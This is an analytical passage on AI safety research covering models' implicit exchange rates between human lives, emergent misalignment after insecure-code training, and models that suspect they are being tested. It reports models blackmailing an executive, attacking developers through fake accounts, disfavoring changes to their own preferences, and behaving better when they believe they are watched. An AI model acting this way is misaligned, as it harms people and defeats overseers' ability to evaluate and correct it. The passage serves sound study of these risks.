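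eWeek reports that in Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why newer models behave better. They may have learned to be more careful or become more likely to suspect a test.

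### Putting a price on lives

Researchers can also test how much weight a model gives to life by making it choose between outcomes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included getting a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked "A" would count as indifferent.

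They then looked for a scale that would explain the answers. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) ÷ √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal bell curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, property rights have 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model picks the parrot about 84% of the time.

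A scale like this works only if a model's choices are reasonably consistent. If a model preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, the three could not be ranked. Such cycles became rarer as models grew more capable, and made up fewer than 1% of the triples that the researchers sampled from the largest models.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve of the form

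*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *b* depend on which group they belong to. Two quantities are worth the same to the model when their utilities are equal. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AI systems above that of some people.

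These results suggest unequal concern rather than hostility, since an exchange rate between lives makes sense only if the model would rather save more people than fewer. The results about AI systems are more worrying, because a superintelligence that preferred AIs to people could have a reason to give the Earth's resources to AIs, much as a moral agent might prefer a thousand happy digital minds to one person.

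The exchange rates sound more dramatic than the choices behind them, because a curve with a logarithm in it can turn a small bias into a large ratio. As an invented example, suppose the number of lives has little effect on a model's choices, so that *a* is 0.1 for both countries, while *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan and the combined spread of the model's answers is 1. Asked to choose between one Japanese and one American life, the model picks the Japanese one Φ(0.23), or 59%, of the time, which is a mild preference. But to make up a gap of 0.23, ln *N* has to rise by 2.3, so it takes ten American lives to balance one Japanese life. The same model would choose two American lives over one only 53% of the time. Its main fault would be giving too little weight to the number of lives, rather than hostility to Americans.

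The wording of the question may also affect the answers. Each option is worded as an observation about the world, and the model has to choose which implied state of the world it would prefer. News that doctors saved ten people in some country might imply that many others there were ill, and a model could be responding to that implication.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' apparent values changed a good deal with the format of the questions. When they repeated the comparison of lives from different countries and allowed a neutral answer, GPT-4o mostly chose it. A forced choice can reveal a bias that a neutral answer would hide, as Mazeika and colleagues argue, but it can also make a random choice look like a real preference. Either way, a bias that disappears when the model can give a neutral answer is a poor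 basis for predicting what a much more capable agent would do.

Two other findings in *Utility Engineering* bear more directly on takeover. Larger models generally disfavored outcomes in which an AI gained power by force, with a few exceptions. They also disfavored outcomes in which their preferences changed, and the stronger the preference, the more they disfavored changing it. Omohundro would expect the second finding, although Mazeika and colleagues stress that it doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes.

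These comparisons show how a model ranks some lives against others, but none of them measures how it weighs keeping people alive against its other goals. We would need to know that to use the formula *F* + *I* > *C*.

### Hostility learned from bad code

The clearest hostility in these experiments came from a GPT-4o model that Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained to write insecure code. In the training examples, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with an undisclosed security hole. Nothing in the examples was about humans or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

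The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight. The fine-tuned model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous suggestions for a user who was merely bored. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50% in more capable models.

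Insecure code alone doesn't explain the change, because the same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for it for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly harm a trusting user, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

A model changed in this way may still refuse harmful requests while expressing hostile views in open conversation, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains. This differs from the usual way of getting bad answers, which is to trick a model into obeying a harmful request. Other researchers have produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial tips or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports instead of code. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*,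 found that the effect varied considerably between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict where it would go wrong afterwards.

Miles Wang, Dan Mossing and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation in June 2025. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature had become much more active after the bad training. The text that normally activated it was mostly quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in an ordinary model made the model malicious, and turning it down in a malicious model improved that model's behaviour. This is stronger evidence that the feature affects behaviour than a correlation alone would be.

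They could also undo the damage. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

Of all the results here, these come closest to hostility in the strict sense, because the model gained nothing by saying that people should be slaves. They don't establish that it wanted people to be enslaved, since most of the evidence consists of things the model said, and an actor can play a murderer convincingly without wanting to kill anyone. But a model with real power might still harm people while only playing a part, if it acted out the part as readily as it spoke it.

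Pessimists can cite this experiment to say that hostility, which most of them consider an unlikely danger, appeared by accident in a model whose developers had tried to make it kind. Optimists can reply that it affected a minority of GPT-4o's answers and that retraining on a few hundred examples removed it. But this repair depends on somebody noticing the problem and being able to retrain the model, and a superintelligence might prevent the retraining.

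### When a model suspects a test

Models now often consider whether they are being tested, so they may behave well in a test and differently in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines this problem. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to Phoenix's summary of the findings.

Considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it, and believing it needn't change anything. But the 2025 blackmail study gives some idea of how large the effect could be. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. Suppose a model behaved like that and took 96% of its runs to be tests. Researchers would then see it misbehave in

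0.96 × 6.5% + 0.04 × 55.1% ≈ 8.4%

of runs, and might think it fairly safe, when its rate in situations it thought were real was more than six times as high. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 is like this. The figures for Opus 4 don't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour either, since the researchers didn't control what the model believed.

In its audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. The model's suspicion that it was being tested shaped some real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, according to results quoted by the LessWrong user cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

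Suspecting a test could also have made the models behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real developers partly because it had concluded that they were simulated. A model might likewise let the executive suffocate because it has correctly recognized that he isn't real. In the research scenario from summer 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and four of the eight where it didn't. That difference is too small to mean much. So we can't correct the results by assuming that models always behave worse when they think they aren't being tested.

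Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it thought the situation was fake. That seems right, at least when the model had poor reasons for thinking so. A superintelligence that could convince itself that humanity was a simulation would be dangerous even if it would never knowingly hurt a real person. Mythos 5 treated its doubts as permission to behave badly, which is a problem for Turchin's hope that an AI unsure whether its world is real would behave well.

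Good behaviour is hard to interpret even when a model does not detect that it is being tested. Developers train models to sound caring, so the same words could come from a model that cares about people or from one that has only learned what a caring assistant says. The blackmail tests show that a model's actions can differ sharply from how it talks, because Claude 4 was generally polite and helpful in conversation. Current models also depend on people for electricity, and people can retrain them or switch them off, so a model could treat people well for instrumental reasons that a superintelligence would no longer have.

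But a superintelligence might not behave like a model that lets a fictional executive die. Training has already changed how newer models behave in such tests, and developers may build a superintelligence quite differently from any of them. Researchers could learn more by varying how much of its goal a model must give up to save a life. If a model lets the executive die when it would otherwise lose its whole goal, they could test whether it still does so when it would lose only 1% of the goal, or a millionth. That would measure the slight concern on which Christiano and Greenblatt's estimates depend, though the results could still be misleading if the model suspected a test.
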